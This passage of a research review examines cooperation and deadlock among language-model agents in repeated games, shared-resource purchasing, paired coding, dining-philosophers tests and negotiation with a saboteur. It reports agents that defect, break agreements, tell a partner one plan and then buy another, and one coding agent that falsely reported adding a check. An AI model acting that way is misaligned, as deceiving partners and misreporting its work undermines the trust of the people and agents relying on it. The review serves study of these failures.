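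The researchers also counted words in the reasoning traces. As the record grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell by 57%, and its use of defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" also fell slightly. This is weak evidence about why cooperation fell, because agents that have been defecting for hundreds of rounds have less cooperation to write about.

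### Replacing the record with a better one

A long record could harm cooperation because of what it contains or because the model handles long prompts poorly. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the Trust Game record at 80 rounds but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
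|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |

In the strongest of these tests, the models cooperated far more when the long record was mostly friendly, so length alone can't explain the collapse in cooperation. Length still matters indirectly, because a longer record lets more defections accumulate.

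All five models also cooperated more with the invented rounds than with a true two-round record. If the invented rounds had only removed the evidence of past defections, the first and last columns should be about equal. A cooperative record seems to encourage further cooperation, much as a hostile one encourages defection.

A variation in the Traveler's Dilemma supports this. It compared an entirely cooperative invented record with one that also contained rounds in which both players made the lowest claim. With two real rounds in each case, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 41.8% to 3.1% when the record included those rounds, and Mistral-7B's fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated almost every time with either record.

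Outside an experiment, fabricating a history of cooperation would be a dangerous way to increase cooperation. An agent that believes its partner has cooperated 78 times could keep trusting a partner that has never cooperated. A shorter record contains only true information, but it also makes it easier for a partner to exploit the agent repeatedly.

### Long and short memories in the same game

Liu and colleagues found that in the Trust Game, agents with an 80-round record cooperated less than partners with a two-round record in the same game, as expected if long memories cause the breakdown in cooperation. This held for all five models they tested. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose short-memory agent cooperated in 32.3% of rounds and long-memory agent in 4.2%.

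However, the published results cover only games in which player one had the short memory. The two players also face different payoffs, so part of the gap could come from their roles. The researchers would need to swap the players' memory lengths to rule this out.

The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because all three players face the same payoffs. One GPT-OSS-20B agent with a two-round record contributed 37.7% of the time, while its two partners with 80-round records contributed 5.0%. Liu and colleagues present the short-memory agent's behaviour as a useful form of forgiveness. But at these rates, that agent would earn about 0.86 points per round, which is less than the 1.19 or so each partner would earn and less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed.

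The results do not always support the claim that long-memory agents reduce a group's cooperation. Groups of three Llama-4-Scout-17B agents contributed 82.6% of the time when all had short memories. The rate was 88.7% with one long-memory agent, 90.1% with two, and 45.8% with three. One short-memory agent may be forgiving enough to prevent a breakdown, but the differences are irregular and there were only a few runs, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

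### Training a model to look ahead

Models that kept cooperating with a long record also wrote more about the future. Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking terms, such as "long-term" and "forgive", and terms about risk or past behaviour, such as "betray" and "pattern". At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50.4% of the counted terms in the combinations that kept cooperating and 34.0% in the others.

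To test whether this way of reasoning causes cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 reasoning traces from the Public Goods Game. They kept only traces that another model rated as strongly forward-looking and logically coherent. The training used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These were the cooperation rates with an 80-round record:

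| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The model had practised only the Public Goods Game, so it learned something that carries over to other games. It can't just have memorised a label, since cooperation has a different label in the Traveler's Dilemma. Its scores on general knowledge and programming tests hardly changed.

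But the model may simply have learned to cooperate. The researchers did not select traces by the final choice, yet 98% of those they selected ended in cooperation. Their list of forward-looking terms made this likely, because it includes "win-win" and the beginnings of "mutual cooperation" and "continue cooperating". The training traces therefore consisted almost entirely of arguments for cooperating, followed by cooperation.

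A better test would compare this training with training on traces that end in cooperation for other reasons, such as habit or fairness. It would also have the trained model play a partner that keeps defecting. Liu and colleagues report only games between copies of the trained model. In those games, an agent that thinks ahead gets the same perfect score as one that always cooperates, even though the latter would lose badly to a defector.

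### Whether written reasoning makes it worse

Liu and colleagues also ran all the games with a prompt that asked for a choice and no explanation. With this prompt and an 80-round record, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100.0% of the time in the Trust Game, compared with 6.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85.2% of the time without written reasoning and 8.0% with it.

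These examples exaggerate the usual effect because the researchers picked the game in which reasoning hurt each model most. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B went the other way, contributing 53.0% of the time with written reasoning and never without it. Averaging all 28 combinations gives a fairer picture:

| Condition | 2-round record | 80-round record |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 77% | 50% |
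| Without written reasoning | 75% | 60% |

A longer record reduced cooperation by 27 percentage points with written reasoning and by 15 without it, so reasoning seems to make the decline worse. The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning for the two GPT-OSS models, because OpenAI trained them to reason before answering and they may have done so even when the prompt asked only for a choice.

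Some of the cooperation without reasoning also looks more like a fixed habit than a response to the other player. In the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100.0% of the time at seven of the eight nonzero record lengths and 60.9% of the time at the other, three rounds. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79.2% of the time with a three-round record and never at any other length. Several of the three-round results are close to those with written reasoning, so the researchers may have used the wrong prompt or copied the wrong figures. The averages above exclude the three-round results.

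#### Earlier evidence from one-off games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had already found that reasoning can reduce cooperation when players have no history. In their public goods game, four players each receive 100 points and decide whether to contribute them. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally, so a player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points.

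GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation sharply. The researchers then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company:

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
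| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

Reasoning may simply have helped the models see that defection earns the most points in a game played once. But the prompt did not tell them to maximise their own points, and they could equally have reasoned about what was best for the group. GPT-4o chose its own reasoning steps, and in one example the last of five was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Claude's cooperation dropped only slightly, which shows that reasoning does not have to lead to defection.

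Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version in which the agents received only the result of the previous round. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

This differs from the pattern Liu and colleagues found. The o1 groups cooperated little from the beginning, so their low cooperation did not come from an accumulating record. GPT-4o contributed less and less when playing with o1, even though it saw only one earlier round at a time.

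#### Reasoning models with a five-round record

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer game, in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds and see the five most recent ones. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses between two groups, only one of which lets members pay to reward or punish each other. Agents then decide how many tokens to contribute to their group's fund.

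Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, about as much as people did in a similar experiment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 14 or 15. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.39, and its contributions fell towards zero as the game went on. The four non-reasoning models became or remained more cooperative over the 15 rounds, although they saw the same five-round record as o1-mini.

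Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but in their results o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, averaging 9.28 tokens at the low setting, 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. Its average payoff fell from 43.71 tokens at the low setting to 36.95 at high. The result at the high setting comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, which alternated between cooperating and defecting.

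Agents in this experiment also received new labels every round, so they could not tell which of the others had defected before or carry on a long feud with a particular agent. A feud therefore cannot explain the decline of o1-mini, which may instead have come from its reasoning that others usually contributed about 10 tokens and that it could earn most by contributing nothing.

### Other models and more recent ones

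An experiment with a different model and game also found that memory can destroy cooperation. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane. At each of 500 steps, each agent could move, then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with every agent nearby. Its prompt included up to three earlier encounters with each neighbour.

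The average cooperation rate was 89.9% with no remembered encounters, 26.0% with one, 13.9% with two and 7.8% with three. Agents with longer memories also spread out, so their average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5. As the record grew, agents interpreted the past more negatively in their written explanations.

Accidental defections were common in the game because the software reversed each chosen move with a probability of 3%. For an agent with 17 cooperative neighbours, there was about a 40% chance at any step that at least one would defect by accident. In the explanation Liu and colleagues propose, such a mistake can start a feud.

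But the effect appeared much sooner than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where a record of one or two rounds usually raised cooperation. One reason may be that agents without a memory could still see their neighbours' current choices, which gave them some of the information that Liu and colleagues' agents lacked.

The agents' assigned personalities also mattered. In the main experiment, the prompt gave each agent scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. When Hishiki and colleagues left out these scores, memory still had an effect, but cooperation remained broadly intact. A model's response to the same kind of record can therefore vary greatly with the rest of its prompt.

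All of these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer ones. It tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 against scripted partners in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A generous script rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating.

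These reasoning models based their choices more narrowly than older models did on how the partner played and on what the prompt said about the partner's reputation. They cooperated almost every time in a control game where cooperating was always more profitable, so their defection depends on the payoffs. In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, their behaviour ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

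The experiment by de Melo and colleagues does not settle whether newer models avoid the memory curse. It did not vary the length of the record, and 20 rounds are too few to produce the long histories that reduced cooperation most. A generous script also keeps offering cooperation after a defection, whereas two copies of the same model can each wait for the other to cooperate first. There are signs that newer models could still make the initial defection that leads to such a deadlock. In the public goods and pricing games of Tewolde and colleagues, most models outside the Gemini family defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round when they knew they would change partners.

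## Repeated splits and abandoned agreements when agents share resources

In most of the two-choice games, agents could communicate only through their moves, so a pair stuck in a bad pattern could not discuss a better one. In the purchasing game that Yao and colleagues published in May 2026, agents could discuss every decision before making it. Pairs still got stuck, although threats appeared in only 2.4% of rounds. Some pairs kept repeating a mediocre split, while others agreed on a split and then bought something else.

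### Private projects and a shared stock

In each round, two agents buy from the same stock of three materials, for example 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each agent has $18 and may buy at most two kinds of material, which it needs for three projects that only it knows about. One project might take 1 stone and 5 wood and earn 9 points each time the agent completes it. Leftover money is worth nothing.

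Each agent can send up to five messages, then submits a purchase without seeing the other's. If their combined purchases exceed the stock of any material, both get nothing. Otherwise, each agent learns its own reward and what the other bought, but not what the other earned.

The 720 four-round games covered all six pairings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including each model paired with itself. The projects stayed the same for all four rounds in half of the games and changed every round in the other half. The researchers also varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. When the goals were fully compatible, both agents could earn their individual maximum in the same round. When the goals conflicted strongly, together they could earn at most about half the sum of their individual maximums.

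Yao and colleagues used only projects for which each model, working alone with both lists, had found the best joint purchase, so hard arithmetic does not explain the failures. When goals conflicted strongly, exchanging messages raised pairs' earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best joint total. But even with messages, pairs exceeded the stock in 15.7% of all rounds and left points unclaimed in many others.

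The best joint total is a debatable standard, because the prompt told each agent to maximise its own reward. When goals conflict, a lower total may suit one agent better, so falling short of the best total is not always a deadlock. Games with compatible goals are easier to judge, because a pair that falls short there could have raised at least one agent's reward without reducing the other's.

### Why a mediocre split is stable

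Two agents can both accept a split even though a better one exists. As an invented example, suppose they share 10 wood and 10 stone, ignoring prices. Agent A can build a house from 8 wood and 2 stone for 12 points, or a shed from 5 of each for 7 points. Agent B can build a tower from 2 wood and 8 stone for 12 points, or the same shed for 7.

If the agents divide everything equally, each builds a shed and gets 7 points, but each gets 12 if A takes most of the wood and B most of the stone. Neither can make this change alone, because if A buys 8 wood while B still buys 5, they exceed the stock and both get nothing.

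Each agent earns 28 points from four rounds of equal splits. If they try to switch after the first round and succeed, each finishes with 7 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 43 points. If they misunderstand each other, lose the second round and return to equal splits, each finishes with 7 + 0 + 7 + 7 = 21. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of working is at least about one in three. A pair that delays the discussion has less reason to start it, because fewer rounds remain in which to benefit, and before the last round the required chance is 58%.

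### Erasing one agent's history

To measure the value of history, the researchers wiped one agent's context after every round in half the games. The other agent kept its own record, but they told it in its prompt that it would face a different opponent each round. The table shows how often two copies of the same model reached the best joint total.

| Model | History of the second agent | Strong conflict | Partial conflict | Compatible goals |
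|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Kept | 43% | 69% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | Wiped | 35% | 64% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept | 25% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wiped | 30% | 59% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Kept | 40% | 54% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Wiped | 25% | 34% | 50% |

On average, wiping the history lowered the share of optimal rounds by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, and raised it by about 4 for Sonnet 4.5. These average changes are not very certain, because each compares two sets of 240 rounds, which gives a standard error of about four points. The true error is larger if rounds within a game tend to have similar outcomes.

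Sonnet 4.5 may depend less on memory because it talks for longer. The other two models often submitted a purchase before using all five messages, while Sonnet usually kept talking. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation by making the other models talk for longer.

Qwen's average combines two opposite effects. Wiping the history made its pairs exceed the stock much more often when their goals conflicted (48% of rounds instead of 30% with strong conflict, and 41% instead of 24% with partial conflict), but it improved their results when their goals were compatible.

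### Repeating a poor split

The reason seems to be that Qwen's pairs copied their previous purchases. The researchers looked at rounds with compatible goals in which a pair stayed within the stock but missed the best total. When both agents kept their history, they bought exactly the same things again in 31 of 51 cases (60.8%). When one agent had forgotten the previous round, they did so in only 5 of 24 (20.8%). The difference is large enough to be convincing despite the small numbers, but a pair that stays stuck for a whole game contributes up to three repeats, so the 31 cases could come from as few as 11 games.

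The other models were also more likely to repeat a poor split if both agents remembered it. Across all games with fixed projects, pairs repeated 40.7% of their poor splits when both agents kept their history and 15.9% after resets. Agents can get stuck this way even if neither has done anything hostile, unlike in the retaliation that Liu and colleagues describe.

The feedback helps explain which mistakes the agents corrected. Pairs repeated their purchases 0.6% of the time after a round that exceeded the stock and 55.1% of the time after any other round. A reward of zero is an obvious sign of a mistake, but a reward of 7 points looks fine unless the agent compares it with what it could have earned. When goals were compatible, an agent could make that comparison from its own project list. Some of Goodyear and colleagues' prompts included regret, which would have made the gap explicit here,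 but Yao and colleagues did not try it.

They cite one sign that agents learn from failure: 83.3% of the rounds after an overdrawn one earned points. But 84.3% of all rounds stayed within the stock, so agents did about as well after an overdrawn round as they usually did.

Many poor splits began with little discussion. In 12.5% of rounds both agents asked for the same quantity of a material, and nearly half of those rounds missed the best total. Agents also sometimes proposed what the other should take before they knew anything about its projects, typically in their first message. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. Accepting a quick proposal saves effort and may be sensible in a single round, but a poor split does more harm when the pair then copies it three times.

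When their goals conflicted, the agents could also have taken turns getting the larger reward, as people often do in the Battle of the Sexes. The agent receiving the larger reward changed every round in only 2.2% of games with fixed projects. That figure includes games with compatible goals, where taking turns was unnecessary, but it still suggests that newer models seldom find this solution on their own.

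### Agreements broken at the moment of purchase

Some pairs found a good split and then failed to carry it out. The judging model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled an abandoned commitment in 41.7% of rounds that exceeded the stock, 20.8% of other rounds that missed the best total, and 7.4% of optimal rounds. Still, the published rates imply that about six in ten abandoned commitments occurred in rounds that stayed within the stock.

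Yao and colleagues describe two ways an agent abandons a split it proposed itself, one of which they call "proposer amnesia". In their example, an agent suggested taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner, which accepted and bought exactly that. The proposer then worked out its purchase again, noticed that 10 wood would let it complete its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, and bought all 10. Together they had asked for 12 wood, so both got nothing.

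The word "amnesia" may be too strong. In its reasoning trace, the agent left out the 2 wood promised to its partner, but it assumed that the partner had taken 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", so it had not forgotten the whole conversation.

In the other type, the agent switches to a purchase that looks better for itself. Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking 6 stone and some gold and leaving 4 stone for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet confirmed the numbers and submitted its purchase. Qwen then calculated that 10 stone would earn 27 points, announced that it would take all 10, and told Sonnet to use "the remaining stone". No stone was left, and both agents got nothing. If Qwen had kept to its 6 stone, it could have completed the same project twice for 18 points.

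This was a mistake even for a completely selfish agent. When a pair has already divided up all of a material, a player who takes more than its share leaves both players with zero if the partner keeps its word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's score. The 27 points were available only if Sonnet bought no stone, and Sonnet had just said it would buy 4.

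At least one broken commitment looks more deliberate. In its reasoning trace, an agent complained that its partner had promised to concentrate on silicon and then bought as much fibre as it could. The agent told the partner that it was leaning towards fibre this time, but bought 9 silicon. Remembering the partner's broken promise may have contributed to the agent breaking its own, though a single example cannot show how often that happens.

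#### How far to trust the labels

A person labelled 40 rounds to check the judge. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The published rates imply that the person found 8 abandoned commitments and the judge found 9, including 6 that both found. This agreement is good enough to show that abandoned commitments are common, but not to measure small differences.

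The label also covers more than broken agreements. It applies when an agent says it is leaning towards stone and then buys something else, even if the partner never replied. The judge also had access to each round's outcome, which may have made it more likely to find a broken promise when a purchase had caused a failure. That would exaggerate the difference between overdrawn rounds and others.

### What full disclosure changed

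To test whether agents broke agreements because they did not know each other's needs, the researchers ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini with both agents' complete project lists in both prompts.

| Measure | Private projects | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that exceeded the stock | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint total earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
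| Equal splits that missed the best total | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor splits that the pair repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds labelled with an abandoned commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disclosure made unnecessary equal splits rarer and raised the average reward, but it did not make the best outcome more common. The rate of abandoned commitments hardly changed. With 480 rounds in each column, a real reduction of a few percentage points could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

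The rate of repeated poor splits doubled. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents with full information settle on a plan early and then see no need to discuss it again. In games with conflicting goals, an agent may also have good reason to keep the current split because it knows the split favours it. The published rate combines all three levels of conflict, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents failing to notice a better option for both.

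Instructions in the prompt had mixed effects. In 20 games with strongly conflicting goals, telling Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 to share their projects at the start raised the proportion of optimal rounds from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about the other's goals lowered it from 20.7% to 16.3%. The researchers say this instruction backfired, but a drop of four points over 80 rounds could easily be chance.

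### Coding partners that want the same result

In Yao's game, an agent that breaks an agreement may hope to gain from it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes this motive. Two coding agents each add a different feature to the same software, and the pair succeeds only if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves two compatible features whose code usually overlaps. The two agents work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's copy. At the end, software tries to merge the two sets of changes.

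Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent writing both features. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly improve success. In one case, the partners agreed on exactly where each would work but failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

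The researchers read 50 failed attempts at coordination and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to commitments that were broken or couldn't be checked, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. The percentages are rough because 32% is only 16 attempts and assigning a single cause to a long exchange takes judgement.

In one example, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't inspect the first agent's copy. Selfishness can't explain this failure, which makes it more likely that some agents in Yao's game also broke agreements because they failed to carry out a plan, not because they were trying to take advantage.

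Successful pairs made more specific commitments, naming files and line numbers, and both partners confirmed who would do what. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, 29.4% of attempts ended in conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Some of this difference may arise because agents find it easier to plan on tasks they understand well, but the difference held at most levels of difficulty.

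*Relic* (2026) reports newer results with Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 of the tasks, one agent succeeded 26 times, while an ordinary pair still succeeded only half as often, 13 times. A pair using *Relic*'s procedure for organising the work, which has no permanent leader, succeeded 28 times, about the same as one agent working alone. This shows that a better procedure can remove most of the loss without a stronger model.

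A more direct remedy for broken agreements is to make them binding. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested agents moved around a board and traded the resources they needed. They cooperated better when they could negotiate contracts than when they could only trade, and contracts that could be written as computer programs worked best. A program leaves an agent less room to reinterpret or forget what it promised, but it is less suitable when circumstances change in ways the parties did not foresee.

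### The dining philosophers and strict deadlock

A pair of agents that repeats a poor split is stuck, but it still earns something every round. Computer scientists use "deadlock" more strictly, for a circular wait in which each party holds something that another needs and none releases it first. Two programs can deadlock if each has locked a file that the other must open.

The standard illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour to release the other fork. Nobody can eat, although everyone eventually could if one philosopher put a fork down.

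LMU's *Dining Philosophers*, a page of university teaching notes, lists livelock and starvation as separate problems. In a livelock, the philosophers keep acting but make no progress, for instance because they all pick up and put down their forks at the same time. Starvation means one philosopher never gets to eat while others do.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the dining philosophers problem to five copies of the same model. At each of up to 30 steps, all the philosophers simultaneously chose to take the left fork, take the right fork, release their forks or wait. The study also tested players that chose legal actions at random.

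| Player | Games with a deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.146 |

The random players had the fewest deadlocks, though three of the models ate more. Each result comes from only 20 or 30 games, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be due to chance. The researchers also counted a deadlock as soon as every philosopher held exactly one fork. Since a philosopher could release its fork on the next step, the deadlock rates don't show how many groups would have resolved the deadlock themselves.

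Random choice does well because the problem is symmetrical. Five copies of one model get almost the same prompt in the same kind of situation, so they tend to reach for the same side. If each philosopher instead tossed a coin to choose its first fork, all five would choose the same side in only one game out of 16 on average.

#### Rules and messages that break the symmetry

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the prompt tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one that misses it waits with empty hands. The philosophers therefore cannot all end up holding one fork each. The deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero in 20 games.

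Asking the philosophers to predict what their neighbours would do also worked, with a deadlock in only one of 20 games. A similar instruction was much less clearly successful in Yao's game, possibly in part because Yao's agents have to decide who gets the better deal, while the philosophers only need to avoid a collision.

A single exchange of messages before each action barely changed the deadlock rate (86.7%), but three exchanges removed the deadlocks. After one message, all five philosophers may have announced the same plan and have no chance to revise it. With three exchanges, they can notice the clash and agree on who waits. The philosophers followed their stated intentions only 76.2% of the time, so a group can avoid deadlock even if its members do not always do what they said.

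Memory did not help noticeably. Philosophers deadlocked in 85% of games when they could see the last three steps and in 90% when they could see the last five. They saw only steps from the current game, not earlier rounds, and 20 games per setting are too few to detect a modest benefit. But the result makes sense, because identical agents that see the same failed moves have no reason to start behaving differently from each other.

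The researchers conclude that the procedure around the agents, not the model's capability, determines whether they deadlock. Their evidence supports the claim about procedure but not the claim about capability. Changing the procedure had a very large effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tried most of the remedies only on that model. Under identical rules, the rates for different models still ranged from 25% to 90%.

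Differences between partners may also have helped in Yao's game. With strongly conflicting goals, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini exceeded the stock in 10.6% of rounds when they played each other, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Sonnet and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Two different models are less likely to try to take the same material at the same time. However, Sonnet did hardly better with Qwen 3.5 Flash than with a copy of itself.

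#### Avoiding deadlock without eating

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models in a version where philosophers act one at a time and get five turns each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The older GPT-5.2 had no deadlocks in 20 games of the turn-by-turn version of *DPBench*. The two tests' rules and prompts differ too much to conclude that GPT-5.4 is worse, but a newer model does not guarantee fewer deadlocks.

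The scoring formula in this second experiment gave 1 point for a game without deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with small deductions for unequal meals and idle turns. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827, almost as much as Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.866, although Claude's groups ate about 2.6 meals per game and Mistral's ate none. Mistral's groups earned points only for avoiding a circular wait.

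## Holdouts and vetoes in multi-party negotiation

When several parties have to approve a deal, it can fail even though most of them want it. Sometimes the deal is worth less to a party than its fallback value. In other cases, a holdout rejects a deal it could accept because it hopes for a better one.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tests group negotiation with a game adapted from a classroom exercise. Six parties negotiate five issues of a building project, such as its funding and location. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total score. After 24 turns, the party proposing the project names a final deal, which succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder.

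GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games when all parties were willing to compromise. When one party secretly wanted the talks to fail, the success rate was 63%, or 58% if the saboteur targeted a particular party. It was 27% when the proposer was greedy. With about 20 games per setting, only the largest of these differences are reliable.

No party could hold out in this game. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the software automatically cast a party's vote for any final deal that met the party's minimum. They also found that in many versions of the game, a single agent that never spoke to the others did about as well as a group that negotiated. The game therefore mostly tests whether the proposer can work out what the others will accept.

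### Giving every party a vote

Sarker and colleagues built on this game in October 2026 but let the agents vote. Five parties negotiate 20 projects in succession, each with 1,024 possible deals. They take turns proposing a complete deal, and the other four vote on it without seeing each other's votes. The first deal that four of the five parties accept, counting the proposer, is final. After 15 failed proposals, each party receives its fallback value. This value is between 60 and 70 points for the honest parties in the main setting, and the best possible deal is worth 100.

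One party is a saboteur that does best if no deal passes. A deal can survive only one rejection, so the saboteur can't block it alone. But when the saboteur rejects another party's proposal, all four honest parties have to accept it for it to pass. Only eight to ten of the 1,024 deals in the main setting meet all four of their minimums.

The honest parties have two negotiating styles. "General" agents are prompted to take any deal that clears their fallback value and includes one or two of their top options. "Hard bargainers" are prompted to reject a deal that barely clears their fallback value, unless they have strong evidence that the others won't offer more. The main setting has two agents of each type, and a second setting has one hard bargainer and three general agents. The second setting also uses different scores, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of having one fewer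 hard bargainer. Each condition covers ten sequences of 20 projects, for a total of 200 rounds.

Only trust scores carry over between projects, so an agent that lost a good deal by waiting has no record of that mistake in the next project.

### Three ways to form a trust score

After each round, every agent reads the full public transcript and updates its trust in the others. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods:

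- In the beta reputation system, the agent counts good acts, such as keeping a commitment, and bad acts, such as raising a new objection without explanation after the others have met the first. The software turns the counts into shares, adds them to earlier evidence that it has reduced by 10%, and calculates trust as (good evidence + 1) ÷ (all evidence + 2). If a party commits three good acts and one bad one in the first round, its score is 1.75 ÷ 3, or about 0.58.
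- In the rubric method, the agent calculates five measures of obstruction. These include how often a party cast one of the two votes that sank a deal, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The agent chooses how to weight them and subtracts the result from 1 to get a rating.
- In the free-form method, the agent chooses its own criteria and gives each party a rating between 0 and 1.

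The last two methods use the moving average described earlier. If a party with a trust score of 0.5 has an obstruction score of 0.6 under the rubric, its rating is 0.4, and its new trust score is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47

A more cooperative party with an obstruction score of 0.3 would move from 0.5 to 0.56. The gap between the two parties is small after one round, but it grows if they keep behaving the same way.

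#### Identifying the saboteur

The researchers counted an assessment as correct only if the saboteur had a lower score than every other party. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. By the fifth round in the main setting, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the method.

Neither the rubric nor the free-form method was best for both models. Over all 20 rounds, Gemini was correct about 98% of the time with free-form ratings and 74% to 77% with the rubric. Grok did better with the rubric (95.5% to 97.4%) than with free-form ratings (75.1% to 89.2%). The beta system was correct about 90% to 95% of the time for both models.

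Some errors arose because an honest hard bargainer can behave much like a saboteur. With the rubric, when Gemini agents voted on a proposal from an agent they had little trust in, that agent was usually an honest hard bargainer. Some agents made the opposite error and trusted the saboteur. In one free-form condition, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its general agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant rejection as a sign of reliability, while the general agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate.

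### Trust scores with and without instructions

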